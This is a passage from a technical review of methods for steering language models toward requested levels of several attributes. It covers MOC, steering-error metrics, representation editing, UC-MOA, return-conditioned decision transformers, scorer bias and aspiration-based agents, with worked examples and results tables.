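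For equal weights, B lies exactly on the ray, while A and C are 7.1 points away, so the selection can favour a response in a dent. A second stage weakens this effect for some users because it generates new training data with only a few of the tuned models, one for each extreme and one for equal weights. Someone who sets weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gets a model trained on answers from the extreme for the first attribute, which could shift it away from the requested balance.

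### What "One Model for All" optimises

*One Model for All* (2026) presents Multi-Objective Control, or MOC, which puts a preference vector p in the prompt of a single language model. The entries of p are non-negative and add up to 1, so they look like ordinary weights. The training objective also uses them as levels:

c₁ p·J − c₂ max(0, MSE(R, p) − φ).

Here J contains the usual reinforcement learning objective for each attribute, R contains the model's average rewards after rescaling, and MSE is the mean squared difference between R and p. The tolerance φ is 0.1. The numbers c₁ and c₂ add up to 1, and the method adjusts them during training to find steps that improve both terms.

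The first term uses p as weights, as in DPA. The second uses p as a target for the average rewards and penalises the model if they are above or below it. Because the formula compares R with p itself, a model with the right ratio of rewards but much higher values would still be penalised. The paper nevertheless describes the penalty as approximately comparing directions, and draws its preferences as rays.

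The objective can rank B above both extremes. Suppose p is (0.5, 0.5), and we divide the scores in the four-response example by 10 and give both terms equal weight. We can use the weighted sum of the scores in place of p·J.

| Policy | Average scores | Weighted sum | MSE | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| Always B | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Always D | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
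| A or C at random | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Always giving B does better than always giving A or always giving C, which is impossible under any weighted sum. But choosing between A and C at random does even better, because the penalty applies to averages.

When the penalty is active, the two terms combine to give the training signal for attribute k a weight of c₁pₖ − c₂(Rₖ − pₖ), which equals pₖ − c₂Rₖ because c₁ and c₂ add up to 1. The higher an attribute already scores, the less weight it gets. For example, if p is (0.9, 0.1), both rescaled rewards are 1, and c₂ is 0.5, then the weights are 0.4 and −0.4, so training lowers the second attribute. A user who meant only that the second attribute mattered little might not expect this.

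### How well it worked

A simple test task shows the difference from plain weights. An agent has 200 steps in which to fish or gather wood, and each attempt succeeds half the time, so the front is a straight line on which the expected totals add up to 100. Agents trained on weighted sums mostly let one objective dominate the other, while a single MOC agent produced mixtures close to the requested ratios. Because the front is straight, the task tests control over the mixture rather than the ability to reach non-supported points.

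The main experiments used Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on a single GPU, with eleven preference vectors for each pair of attributes. The table compares MOC with Rewards-in-Context, Rewarded Soups and separate reinforcement learning runs for five weightings. Kendall's tau is 1 when the resulting trade-offs are in the same order as the requested preferences.

| Attributes | Measure | MOC | Rewards-in-Context | Separate runs | Rewarded Soups |
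|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, helpfulness | Hypervolume | 14.18 | 6.69 | 6.77 | 6.10 |
| | Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | Hypervolume | 10.22 | 9.26 | 9.05 | 8.91 |
| | Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

MOC's clearest advantage is the quality of its front, especially for humour and helpfulness. Two methods that use only weights also put their results in exactly or almost exactly the right order, so ordering cannot show whether the target term adds anything. MOC kept the right order for preferences it had not seen in training. Control was weaker with three attributes, where MOC's average tau was 0.66, compared with 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context.

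To find out what each term contributes, the team trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on harmlessness and helpfulness, leaving out one term at a time:

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 10.91 | 0.96 |
| Weighted sum only | 6.33 | 0.56 |
| Target penalty only | 1.87 | 0.02 |

Adding the target to the weighted sum improved both control and quality, but the target alone gave the user no control. It probably failed partly because of how the rewards are rescaled. The running average of each reward becomes 1, and a reward two standard deviations below that average becomes 0. A request for (0.5, 0.5) therefore sets a target one standard deviation below average on both attributes, and without the weighted sum, training mostly pushes the model towards worse answers.

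## How closely the output matches the requested levels

Kendall's tau measures only whether the results are in the right order, so a model asked for detail levels of 2, 4 and 6 could return 7, 8 and 9 and still get a perfect tau. Users who request specific levels also need to know how far the output is from the target and how much the model changed attributes they wanted to keep the same.

### Measuring the miss

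*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures steering error when a user wants an existing text changed. The error is the straight-line distance between the target scores and the new text's scores, and it has two parts. The first lies along the line from the original scores to the target and measures how far the model overshot or undershot the requested change. The second is at right angles to that line and measures change the user did not ask for.

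- **Miscalibration** is the miss along the line, divided by the distance from the original to the target.
- **Orthogonality**, their measure of side effects, is the miss at right angles, divided by the distance from the original to the result.

Suppose a user has response D, at (3, 3), and asks for one more point of detail with brevity unchanged, so the target is (4, 3). The last column shows the largest amount by which the response falls below a requested level.

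| New response | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 6.71 | 6.00 | 0.39 | 3 |
| B (4, 4) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| C (0, 10) | 8.06 | 4.00 | 0.92 | 4 |
| D (3, 3), unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

B and D have the same steering error, although B adds the requested detail and D does nothing. Steering error, like goal programming, penalizes B for being one point briefer than requested, so the largest shortfall is the better measure for anyone who would welcome a shorter answer.

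Orthogonality can also be misleading on its own. A changes brevity by 3 points and B by only 1, but A has the lower figure because its detail changed much more.

### Side effects in rewriting

Chang and colleagues used these measures to test models released between 2023 and 2025. The models rewrote texts to change their reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary or length. The researchers measured these attributes with fixed formulas and scaled the scores from 0 to 1. The main test had 64 texts with 32 goals each, and every goal required changing three attributes while keeping the fourth the same. The prompts described the changes in words such as "slightly" and "much", so the researchers sorted the scores into bands of equal width before calculating errors.

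Median steering error was 0.429 for GPT-4.1 and 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B, while picking levels at random would give 0.770. Larger models were better at judging the size of a change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects, measured by orthogonality, hardly improved with size, and the lowest median for any model was 0.718.

Some side effects follow patterns in ordinary writing, where difficult texts tend to be formal. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions. Requests for other conflicting attributes, such as more detail and more brevity, may also produce larger errors because they too go against the usual pattern.

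More elaborate prompts reduced miscalibration but left large side effects. Generating several answers and keeping the one closest to the target worked better. With four tries, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than that of any model with one try. The small model could therefore produce good answers, but rarely did. Each doubling of tries lowered the error by at most 0.031.

The team also trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. This test covered only two attributes, difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of them. The table gives averages.

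| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 tries | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full error beat choosing the best of 128 answers, but side effects rose slightly. The untrained model copied the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which makes its side-effect figure look better than it should. Training on either component of the error alone made the other component worse.

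### Ten levels of one attribute

Models differ in how much they change their output in response to words such as "slightly". Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, asked models for ten levels of anger, happiness, formality, understandability or conciseness. They measured conciseness by counting words. For the other attributes, GPT-4 judged which of two responses showed more of the attribute, and the researchers converted these comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

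To find a phrase that would produce each level, they then tried 20 candidates, measured the results and kept the ten that worked best for each model and attribute. The table shows GPT-4's errors, apparently in steps of the ten-level scale, with the phrases chosen for it, with those chosen for the other models, and with a fixed scale from "extremely not" to "extremely".

| Attribute | Phrases fitted to GPT-4 | Phrases fitted to other models | Fixed scale | Spread with fitted phrases |
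|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Happiness | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| Formality | 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.75 | 1.07 |
| Understandability | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.01 | 1.06 |
| Conciseness | 0.79 | 1.63 | 7.17 | 3.41 |

The best phrase for a level could be surprising, and it depended on the model. For level 3 of formality, it was "Highly Inappropriate" for GPT-4 and a neutral description for Llama 2 70B. The order of the phrases also differed between models, so a user who moves to a stronger word may get a weaker effect. GPT-4 is now an old model, but switching models will probably still require repeating the fitting.

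The errors in the table are for the average result at each level. Large misses can cancel out in an average, as they do when a model alternates between A and C, so Zhou and colleagues also report the standard deviation. GPT-4's standard deviation was larger than its average error for all five attributes, so a single answer could easily be a level or more away from the one requested.

### Editing the model's internal state

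Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, steer a model without relying on its reading of a phrase or number. As the model writes, a small network uses the model's internal state, h, to predict the scores of the finished response. If the predicted scores vᵢ differ from the targets τᵢ, the method adjusts the state before the model continues:

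h ← h − α∇ₕ Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − τᵢ)².

The gradient ∇ₕ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the adjustment moves the state the other way. The step size is α, and the weights wᵢ were all 1 in the experiments.

The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B on two datasets with five attributes, each scored from 0 to 4. Distance is the sum of the five differences from the target. The team counted a response as a success only when all five scores matched, and left out responses that already matched without steering.

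| Dataset and target | Distance, unsteered | Distance, edited | Success, prompting | Success, best competitor | Success, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (4, 4, 4, 2, 2) | 2.19 | 2.16 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| HelpSteer2 (3, 3, 3, 2, 2) | 2.76 | 2.63 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| Code-UltraFeedback (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) | 2.29 | 2.08 | 6.8% | 13.6% | 17.5% |
| Code-UltraFeedback (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | 2.95 | 1.95 | 6.1% | 16.7% | 30.7% |

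The best competitor in the last three rows was a method from *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which changes the internal state only at selected tokens. Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 5.1 times over the best baseline, but that figure matches the comparison with prompting in the last row. The largest gain they list over the best competitor is 2.7 times, on a different model.

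Matching five scores at once is a strict test. A model that got each score right 60% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right in only 8% of responses. But the distances from the target are also discouraging, since on HelpSteer2 editing barely moved the average response closer.

Even imprecise control can help find new trade-offs. Zhang and colleagues took the non-dominated responses from an initial sample, set targets halfway between neighbouring ones, and steered towards those in the largest gaps. For coherence and complexity, this raised the number of non-dominated responses from 29 to 69. In the four-response example, the target halfway between A and C is (5, 5). No response reaches it, but B is the closest, so the search could find B, which no weighted sum selects.

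### Why a number in the prompt is fragile

SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context write the requested scores as text. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *UC-MOA* that this requires judging how close one set of numbers is to another, which language models often can't do. A model that has seen few examples labelled 3.9 should benefit from those labelled 4.0, but the two labels are different strings, so the model has to learn that they mean nearly the same thing, and do so for every attribute at once.

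Existing image generators also follow numeric levels poorly, which *AttriCtrl* (2025) attributes mainly to text encoders designed for discrete tokens rather than continuous values. *AttriCtrl* lets users set qualities such as detail on a scale from 0 to 1, and measures the average difference between requested and obtained values.

Cheng and colleagues do not test this explanation separately. Their method differs from Rewards-in-Context in several ways, so its better results do not show that the numbers caused Rewards-in-Context's weaker results.

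### Replacing levels with utility functions

UC-MOA (Utility-Conditioned Multi-Objective Alignment) uses a library of about ten utility functions, each of which turns a response's vector of scores into one measure of its quality. The functions are small neural networks that can be non-linear, but raising any score always raises the result. The team trains them to differ in both value and slope.

UC-MOA labels each training response with the function that gives it the highest percentile. It then adds a marker with that function's index to the prompt and trains the language model to produce the response. The index serves as a name, so function 5 need not resemble function 6. Afterwards, the model generates new responses, and UC-MOA labels them, filters them and trains on the best.

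Suppose the library had only two functions, the weaker of the two scores and their average. With the base model's responses as data, the percentiles (the share of responses that score no higher) would be:

| Response | Percentile by weaker score | Percentile by average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 100 | Average |
| B | 100 | 20 | Weaker score |
| C | 80 | 100 | Average |
| D | 90 | 10 | Weaker score |

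A model that learned these labels perfectly would respond to "weaker score" with B half the time and with D, which B dominates, the other half. Cheng and colleagues prove that UC-MOA's policies are efficient in a sense that covers the whole distribution of results, but the proof assumes that each function's policy maximises that function's expected value. Imitating labelled examples does not ensure this, as the mixture of B and D shows.

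A person can give a vector of preferences, which UC-MOA converts into target scores. It then selects the function with the highest value at that target. In the two-function example, it would never clearly select "weaker score", because the average of two scores is higher than the weaker one when they differ and equal to it when they match, as at (4, 4). Training the functions to differ makes this kind of imbalance in the library less likely but does not rule it out.

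Users can instead rate a few sample responses, and UC-MOA finds the function that best predicts their ratings. Ratings of 0 for A and C, 4 for B and 3 for D would match "weaker score" exactly. This seems the safer way to choose a function.

### What UC-MOA gains and loses

Cheng and colleagues tested UC-MOA with Llama 2 7B on the same two tasks as Rewards-in-Context. UC-MOA produced better fronts of average scores overall. Training for the assistant task took 11.3 GPU hours, compared with 20.3 for Rewards-in-Context on the same hardware. Replacing the utility functions with linear ones made the fronts somewhat worse, but they were still strong. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from other parts of the method.

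In a test of control on a task that trades harmlessness against humour, the model was given the marker for the ninth of ten functions. After rescaling, its responses averaged 0.68 on that function and between 0.49 and 0.58 on the other nine. The model did respond to the marker, but the test covered only one of the ten functions.

In a user study, twelve people each compared five pairs of answers from UC-MOA and Rewards-in-Context, without knowing which was which. UC-MOA won 46 of the 60 votes. Cheng and colleagues report that this result would be very unlikely by chance, but their calculation treats the votes as independent even though all 60 concern only five pairs of answers. The study's purpose is also unclear, because the paper describes participants as choosing the answer that better combined humour and helpfulness, while the instructions described the study as being about which responses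 people find more humorous. Nobody requested a level, so the votes measure which answers people liked, not how accurately either system followed a target.

Users of UC-MOA can't ask for a specific level, such as 4 points of detail, and check whether they got it. Even if they supply levels, the system only uses them to choose from a short list of functions, and two quite different targets can lead to the same function. Users also can't easily tell what a given function favours, because it is a neural network rather than a stated preference for detail or brevity.

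### When a policy ignores its target

Writing targets as digits may not be the only reason models miss them. Decision transformers, which are transformer policies conditioned on a desired return, receive that return as a numerical input rather than as text, yet it has no effect on the behavior of many of them.

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) examined why a decision transformer's actual return can differ from the requested one. A transformer's attention mechanism combines information from its inputs using weights that add up to 1. In the original decision transformer, trained to control a simulated four-legged robot, the robot's state received almost all the weight, leaving very little for the desired return. The robot far exceeded its target at every level the team requested.

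Their own model, RADT, processes desired returns in a separate attention layer that attends only to them. It also uses the desired return at each step to rescale the information about that step. The team tested seven evenly spaced targets, scaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 100. The table gives the average absolute error for some of the tasks.

| Task | Original decision transformer | RADT |
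|---|---|---|
| Ant, mixed-quality data | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 16.3 | 6.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-quality data | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Breakout | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |

A policy that ignored its target and always scored 50 would have an error of 28.6. The original model's error of 23.2 on the first task is therefore not much better than having no control, and on HalfCheetah neither model's error is below 28.6. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the HalfCheetah result to its training data, in which most returns fall within a narrow range. RADT cut the average error by 44.6% across the robot simulation tasks and by 65.5% across the Atari games.

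Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found that large gaps between requested and achieved returns persisted in several newer versions, including RADT. Some of these models also learn to choose actions with a high estimated value, which improves their best results but pushes them towards high returns even when the user asks for low ones. Yang and Zhang add a penalty whenever a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. This penalty depends only on the order of the results, so a policy that always achieved half the requested return would incur none. Accuracy still has to come from imitating the data.

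### When the scorer is wrong

All these measured errors depend on the scorer. Zhang and colleagues, like the DPA team, used the same reward model for training and for judging the output, so their success rates may not reflect how often the method would satisfy a reader.

Even a scorer with no overall bias causes systematic misses. Suppose that true detail scores are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and that the scorer adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Among responses that it scores at s, the average true score is

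5 + [2²/(2² + 1²)](s − 5) = 5 + 0.8(s − 5).

A system whose outputs always scored exactly what the user requested would therefore have a measured error of zero, but the actual level of its text would average 8.2 when the user asked for 9 and 1.8 when the user asked for 1. Extreme scores are more likely to include errors that push them away from the average, so the gap between the requested and actual levels grows as the target moves away from the average. The gap could be larger for a method that searches for high scores by adjusting the model's internal state, if it finds changes that raise the score more than the actual level.

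Real scorers also have biases, which differ between scorers. *BiasReducer* (2026) compared five reward models and found that the ranking of response attributes varied with both the model and the benchmark. A detail score of 4 may mean different things from different models.

In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) directly compared two scorers on a small sample. They steered models towards particular tones and debating styles, and measured success with a classifier that reads the model's internal state. They then took 15 cases in which the classifier's scores for two steering methods differed widely, and used a language model to judge the text itself. Both scorers rated the same method higher in 10 of the 15 cases. Unrelated scorers would agree at least that often by chance about 15% of the time.

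Chang and colleagues used fixed formulas partly to keep this kind of error out of their results. A formula always gives the same text the same score, but that score can still differ from a reader's judgement. Their measure of reading difficulty depends on word and sentence length, so splitting a long sentence in two lowers the measured difficulty even if the argument is just as hard to follow.

Zhou and colleagues checked their ratings against human judgments. People picked the response with more of a quality about as often as the ratings predicted, which supports the order of the ratings and the gaps between them. People may still disagree about what a rating of 4 means, as the HelpSteer2 annotators did.

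## Computing a target that can be met

The prompt determines which levels a response can reach. A one-word answer can be complete for a question about a date, but not for one about the causes of a war. Users choose levels without seeing which ones are attainable, so a request that is easy to meet for one prompt may be impossible for the next.

When they proposed DPA, Wang and colleagues objected that SteerLM lets users request combinations of attribute levels that may be unattainable. In their example, a user asks for a summary of "Romeo and Juliet" with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. It may be impossible to summarise the play that well in so few words, and SteerLM may then give an uncontrolled response. Their comparison of five methods lists SteerLM as the only one without a "feasibility guarantee". However, a method can easily provide this guarantee if its users don't request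 levels. Users of ordinary preference training set neither levels nor weights, and users of DPA set only weights.

A target can be badly chosen in several ways. In the four-response example, (6, 6) is too high because no response meets both levels, although A has more than enough detail and C has more than enough brevity. The target (3, 3) is too low because B beats it on both attributes, but a score-conditioned model returns D, and the user may never learn that B was available. The target (4, 2) is off the front, and no response has exactly those levels. B meets it with 2 points of brevity to spare, but a model that has learned to match labels has no examples of (4, 2) for this prompt, just as it has none of (10, 10).

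The table lists five remedies and whether they allow a user to get B.

| Remedy | User supplies | System computes | Can the user get B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert weights | Weights | A target, from a fixed formula | Not by asking for its levels |
| Offer a menu | A choice from a list | Efficient points already produced | Yes, if B is on the list |
| Apply an achievement function | Any levels | The best of several sampled responses | Yes, if the sample contains B |
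| Estimate ranges | Levels within the limits shown | The best and worst level of each attribute | Yes, but most targets within the limits are infeasible |
| Keep the target feasible at each step | A set of acceptable average scores | What is still attainable after each step | Yes, but a mixture of other responses may also qualify |

### Converting weights into targets

In Rewards-in-Context (RiC), the user supplies weights and a formula turns them into the levels that go into the prompt. To derive the formula, Yang and colleagues replace the unknown attainable set with a simple shape. They scale each attribute's scores to run from 0 to 1, assume the scaled scores zᵢ can take any values for which Σ zᵢᵖ is at most 1, and find the point with the highest weighted sum.

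With p = 2 and two attributes, the assumed front is a quarter circle, and the best point is

zᵢ = wᵢ / √(Σ wⱼ²).

With p = ∞, the assumed set is a square, in which every attribute can reach its maximum at once. The best point would then be the maximum on every attribute regardless of the weights, so Yang and colleagues add a rule that lowers the request for attributes with small weights. For N attributes,

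zᵢ = 1 if wᵢ ≥ 1/N, and zᵢ = N wᵢ otherwise.

The requested level is the lowest score plus zᵢ times the range. The table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 10, along with those of a simpler linear rule that sets zᵢ equal to wᵢ.

| Weights (detail, brevity) | Linear | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (5, 5) | (7.07, 7.07) | (10, 10) |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (7, 3) | (9.19, 3.94) | (10, 6) |
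| (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |

In the four-response example, only the targets in the last row are feasible, and A matches them exactly. No weights produce the target (4, 4), because the two levels add up to at least 10 under all three rules. The user must again set weights, even though the model takes levels as its input.

The user might still get B by accident. If the model always gave the response closest to its target in straight-line distance, the rule for p = ∞ would lead to B whenever the weight on detail was between 0.325 and 0.675. But training does not ensure this when the target is unlike any of the model's training examples.

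With three or more attributes, the rule for p = ∞ also gives the same target to some users with different weights. Weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.35, 0.2) both become (10, 10, 6), because the rule sets the target to the maximum for any weight of at least a third.

Yang and colleagues compared the three rules on the assistant and summary tasks. The rules for p = 2 and p = ∞ performed almost identically, and both reached better fronts than the linear rule. The scale they used may explain the difference. They set the limits of each attribute at about four standard deviations above and below the average, so that a few extreme scores would not stretch the range. With equal weights, the linear rule therefore sets the target for both attributes at exactly the average. The rule for p = 2 sets it about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and the rule for p = ∞ sets it 4 above.

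This result also weakens the objection to SteerLM. If scores were normally distributed, only about five of the 160,000 responses in the assistant data would be at least four standard deviations above average on one attribute, and almost certainly none would be on two. RiC used such targets in its main experiments and still had better average scores than its competitors. Setting targets too high therefore does not always make the output uncontrolled, although averages would not reveal occasional bad answers.

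The conversion takes almost no compute, but it uses the same limits for every prompt. Yang and colleagues leave context-dependent adjustments to future work. Zhu and colleagues fitted a more conservative regression to expert episodes, but its users also set weights rather than levels.

### Offering a menu

A system can avoid impossible targets by listing only results that it has already produced. Users of Pareto Conditioned Networks choose from such a list, and Reymond and colleagues point out that this lets them see the consequences of each choice in advance. Users who change their minds can pick another result without retraining the network. In the four-response example, the list would be (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), and the user could choose B as easily as A or C.

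A robot or submarine may use the same menu many times, but a language model needs a new one for each prompt. *Large Language Models as Amortized Pareto-Front Generators for Constrained Bi-Objective Convex Optimization* (2026) describes how to build one when a language model proposes solutions to a mathematical problem with two objectives:

1. Sample many candidates from the model.
2. Remove duplicates and any candidates that break the problem's constraints.
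3. Sort the rest into fronts. The first contains the candidates that no other dominates, the second contains those that become non-dominated once the first front is removed, and so on.
4. Choose a fixed number of candidates from the first front, spaced evenly along it, and turn to later fronts only if there are too few.

If the sample included all four responses, a menu of three would contain A, B and C. A menu of four would also have to include D, which is dominated, so a system that serves users directly should offer a shorter menu instead of adding dominated responses.

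The menu can include B only if the model has sampled it. Since B makes up a tenth of the base model's output, a 95% chance of including it requires 29 samples. The system can generate these in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait 29 times as long. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) notes that the delay grows only modestly with the number of samples. But the system still has to generate and score 29 responses instead of one.

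Menus also get longer as attributes are added. If the scores were independent, on average about 4 of 29 responses would be non-dominated with two attributes, and about 19 with five. A user might prefer naming the levels to choosing among 19 combinations of five scores.

A stored menu can become outdated. If developers fine-tune the model again, it may no longer produce the listed results, and if they replace the reward model, the same response may get different scores. In a task with random events, an entry may also come from a lucky run, so the system should run each policy several times and list its average. These problems don't matter if the menu contains finished responses to the current prompt, because the user receives the listed response itself.

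### Moving any request to an efficient response

An achievement function accepts any levels, feasible or not. Ceyhan notes that users can mix ambitious levels with realistic ones. The simplest approach for a language model is to sample several responses, score them, calculate the achievement function for each, and return the response with the highest value.

For the requests (3, 3), (4, 4), (6, 6) and (10, 10), the function ranks B first and D second, with A and C tied for last. The table shows how often sampling from the base model would return each response.

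| Samples | B | D | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 4 | 34% | 25% | 41% |
| 16 | 81% | 16% | 3% |
| 29 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |

With 16 samples, a weighted sum with equal weights almost never selects B, while the achievement function selects it about four times in five. Both require the same amount of sampling, so the gain comes entirely from changing the selection rule.

The guarantee of efficiency covers only the sampled responses, so the system returns D if the sample contains D but not B. Likewise, a negative value means only that no sampled response meets the request. The system could tell a user who asked for (10, 10) that the closest answer it found was 6 points short on each attribute, and offer to draw more samples.

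*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* steers a model towards high values while it generates crystal structures. Steering this way might find B with fewer samples than ranking finished responses.

### Estimating the range for each prompt

A system can also help users by showing them which levels are realistic before they choose. Wierzbicki writes that any system for this kind of optimization must be able to estimate the range of each objective. The usual limits are the ideal and nadir points, and Barbati and Greco note that these may help users understand what is attainable.

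For a language model, the system could sample responses to the prompt, discard the dominated ones and take the best and worst remaining scores on each attribute. These estimates improve as the system collects more results. The ideal point is not readily available in reinforcement learning either, so *GraphAllocBench* uses a moving estimate.

In the four-response example, each attribute would range from 0 to 10. These limits are correct but not very helpful, because a target with positive levels on both attributes is feasible only if neither level is above 4. A user who picked both levels at random within the limits would have an 84% chance of picking an infeasible target. The "Romeo and Juliet" request has the same problem. A summary can be very helpful or very short, so both levels would be within their limits, but perhaps no summary is both.

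Limits that change as the user chooses would be more informative. Once the user set a minimum for detail, the system could show the highest brevity among the sampled responses that met it:

| Minimum detail | Highest brevity available |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| Above 0, up to 4 | 4 |
| Above 4, up to 10 | 0 |

A user who wanted moderate detail would see that a brevity of 4 was available, and how much brevity they would lose by asking for more detail. Showing this requires no more samples than finding the fixed limits. Estimating separate ranges for each prompt would not make RiC's targets feasible, because its formula would still convert equal weights into (10, 10) here.

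*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* suggests setting the thresholds in its method, SITAlign, by checking which reward scores correspond to acceptable answers. In one test, a Zephyr model answered prompts from a safety dataset, and a reward model scored the answers between −36 and 0 for harmlessness. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers with scores of −12 or higher to be harmless, so −12 is a reasonable threshold. This procedure doesn't establish whether the response to a particular prompt can reach the threshold.

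SITAlign does estimate what is attainable while generating a response. For each likely next token, it samples completions and scores them with every reward model. If it considered ten tokens at each step, a 100-token response would require at least 1,000 sampled completions, far more than the 29 needed for a menu.

The user still can't tell from these estimates when a threshold is impossible to meet. SITAlign weights each threshold with a multiplier, and if a threshold is out of reach, the exact multiplier has no finite value. To save time, SITAlign approximates the multiplier, and the approximation is usually finite even then, so generation continues as if the threshold could be met.

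### Keeping the target feasible at every step

When an agent acts over many steps, a bad choice or an unlucky event can make a feasible target impossible to meet. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) address this in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* by adjusting the target after each step. Their agents aim for a given result instead of maximising a reward.

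*Aspiration Based Designs 2: Formal Framework, Basic Algorithm* explains the idea for a single attribute, using the example of a household robot that goes out to buy apples. The robot can walk to the market, take public transport, which arrives in time with a probability of two thirds, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. For each action, the robot calculates the lowest and highest average number of apples it could end up with. Suppose the target is an average of 2.5 apples. The robot moves the target to the nearest value within each action's range:

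| First action | Range of average results | Adjusted target |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The robot then picks one action whose adjusted target is at or below 2.5 and another whose adjusted target is at or above it, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average 2.5. If it picks staying and walking, it walks with probability five sixths. If it picks staying and public transport, it always takes public transport, which can meet the target by itself.

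Suppose the robot takes public transport. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. This is higher than 2.5 to make up for the trips on which it arrives too late and buys nothing. The robot then buys three apples with probability 3/4 and six otherwise.

The post proves that this method meets the target on average if the target is within the range for the starting state and the agent's model of the world is correct. A target of 7 is outside the range of 0 to 6, so the robot would detect before leaving home that it could not meet the request.

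The guarantee does not cover individual trips. On public transport, the robot returns with no apples a third of the time, three half the time and six the rest of the time. This variation may be acceptable for weekly shopping, where the differences even out. According to the post, simply alternating between the highest and lowest results could be catastrophic in other tasks. An agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate might choose at random between causing an ice age and runaway warming. The step-by-step method can choose less extreme actions, but its basic version does not limit how much the results vary.

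### Several attributes at once

When there are several attributes, Dima and colleagues replace the single target with an aspiration set, which contains every combination of average totals that the user would accept. One example is to buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most €1 each. The attainable set can have a complicated shape, so the algorithm approximates it from the inside with a simpler shape. With two attributes, this is a triangle whose corners are the average results of three policies. At each step, the algorithm moves a copy of the aspiration set into the triangle for each action it considers, shrinks the copy if necessary, and mixes the actions so that the average stays within the original set. It adjusts the set again after observing the next state.

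In the four-response example, (4, 4) lies inside the triangle with corners at A, C and D, so an aspiration set containing only that point is feasible. Always giving B would satisfy it, as would giving A and C a quarter of the time each and D the other half. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing actions that reduce the variance of the results, which would favour B.

A more reliable solution is to set a target for the probability of an event, which the algorithm can also handle. Suppose each response counts as 1 if it has at least 4 points for both detail and brevity, and as 0 otherwise. Only B counts as 1, so to average at least 0.95, the agent must give B at least 95% of the time.

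Wierzbicki's method would look for B, but an agent that aims for exactly (3, 3) has no reason to. Dima and colleagues avoid maximisation because an agent that maximises an imperfect measure may take extreme actions to raise it. For a language model, the better choice depends on how much we trust the scorer. If the scores are accurate, stopping at (3, 3) misses an available improvement, but if high scores often reflect the scorer's mistakes, stopping at the requested level may be safer.

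The algorithm's most demanding requirement is a world model with a finite list of states and actions, the probability of every transition, and a guarantee that the agent never returns to an earlier state. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions. Finding suitable policies for the corners seems to take few attempts. For two attributes, the expected number would be five if the policies' results lay in random directions around the target. Once preparation is complete, the time per step grows in proportion to the number of actions.

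Text generation meets some of these conditions, since each token lengthens the text and adding one has a certain result. But there are far too many possible texts to list. Dima and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to estimate the corners instead, and report that early experiments with one attribute were promising. The guarantee would then depend on how accurate the estimates are.

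## How people set and revise reference points

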